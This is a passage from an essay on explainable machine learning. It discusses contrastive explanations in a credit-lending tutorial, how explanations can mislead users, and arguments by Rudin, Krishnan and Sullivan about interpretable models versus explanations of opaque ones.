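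This is a practical way to avoid useless explanations, but it doesn't measure understanding. Players in the alien zoo fed their animals better without being able to say which plants mattered. A refused applicant may also have good reason to want an explanation when she has no decision left to make, for example because she suspects the lender treated her unfairly.

Explanations that people find clear can also mislead them. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues warned in 2025 that people trust explanations too readily, so an output can follow all the usual advice on good explanations and still deceive, as they showed in a user study. Tekkesinoglu adds in *When Explanations Deceive* (2026) that a method's technical limits and people's biases can cause deception even without bad intentions. CEM's result for applicant 9 could easily mislead a loan officer, because it doesn't show that the method had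 erased the applicant's debts.

### Readable models instead of explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models that people can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She says that explaining opaque models perpetuates bad practice and could cause serious harm. She also argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the model.

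This is a strong argument against imitations such as LIME's linear models or Páez's trees. It is weaker against pertinent negatives, which leave a lot out but don't imitate the classifier and can be true without exception. Rudin's conclusion, though, doesn't depend on explanations being false. The credit tutorial's readable models were about as accurate as its neural network, and someone who has read two rules can answer every what-if question about them, including the contrastive ones. For decisions like these, a bank that chooses the network and explains it with CEM gives its customers less understanding and gains little accuracy.

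Choosing between a readable classifier and an opaque one is harder with photographs of skin lesions, where the readable one may be less accurate. If the opaque model saves more lives, contrastive explanations that help doctors notice some of its mistakes are worth having even if they give only partial understanding.

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people can use algorithms responsibly without it. For example, an auditor can check for discrimination by comparing the refusal rates of racial groups, without explaining any single decision. If a lender refused applicants from one district, this comparison would expose it more directly than explanations of individual decisions would.

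Krishnan is right that explanations are often a roundabout way to test a model, but her alternative works less well for individuals. Equal refusal rates would not help an applicant whose missed payments were recorded by mistake, because she needs to know that they counted against her before she can challenge them. A pertinent positive that listed them would give her a reason to check her file.

Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that a model needs both stronger outside evidence and more transparency when its mistakes would do more harm. A contrastive explanation may therefore be enough for a film recommendation but not for a medical diagnosis, even if the two classifiers are equally opaque.

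Páez cites the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's observation that a deep decision tree or a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a short, readable model can use inputs that nobody can interpret. Both rules in the credit tutorial depend on the external risk estimate, so applicant 1272 can see exactly how an estimate of 65 led to refusal. But the rules don't show why the estimate was 65, because the model doesn't include the formula that produced it.
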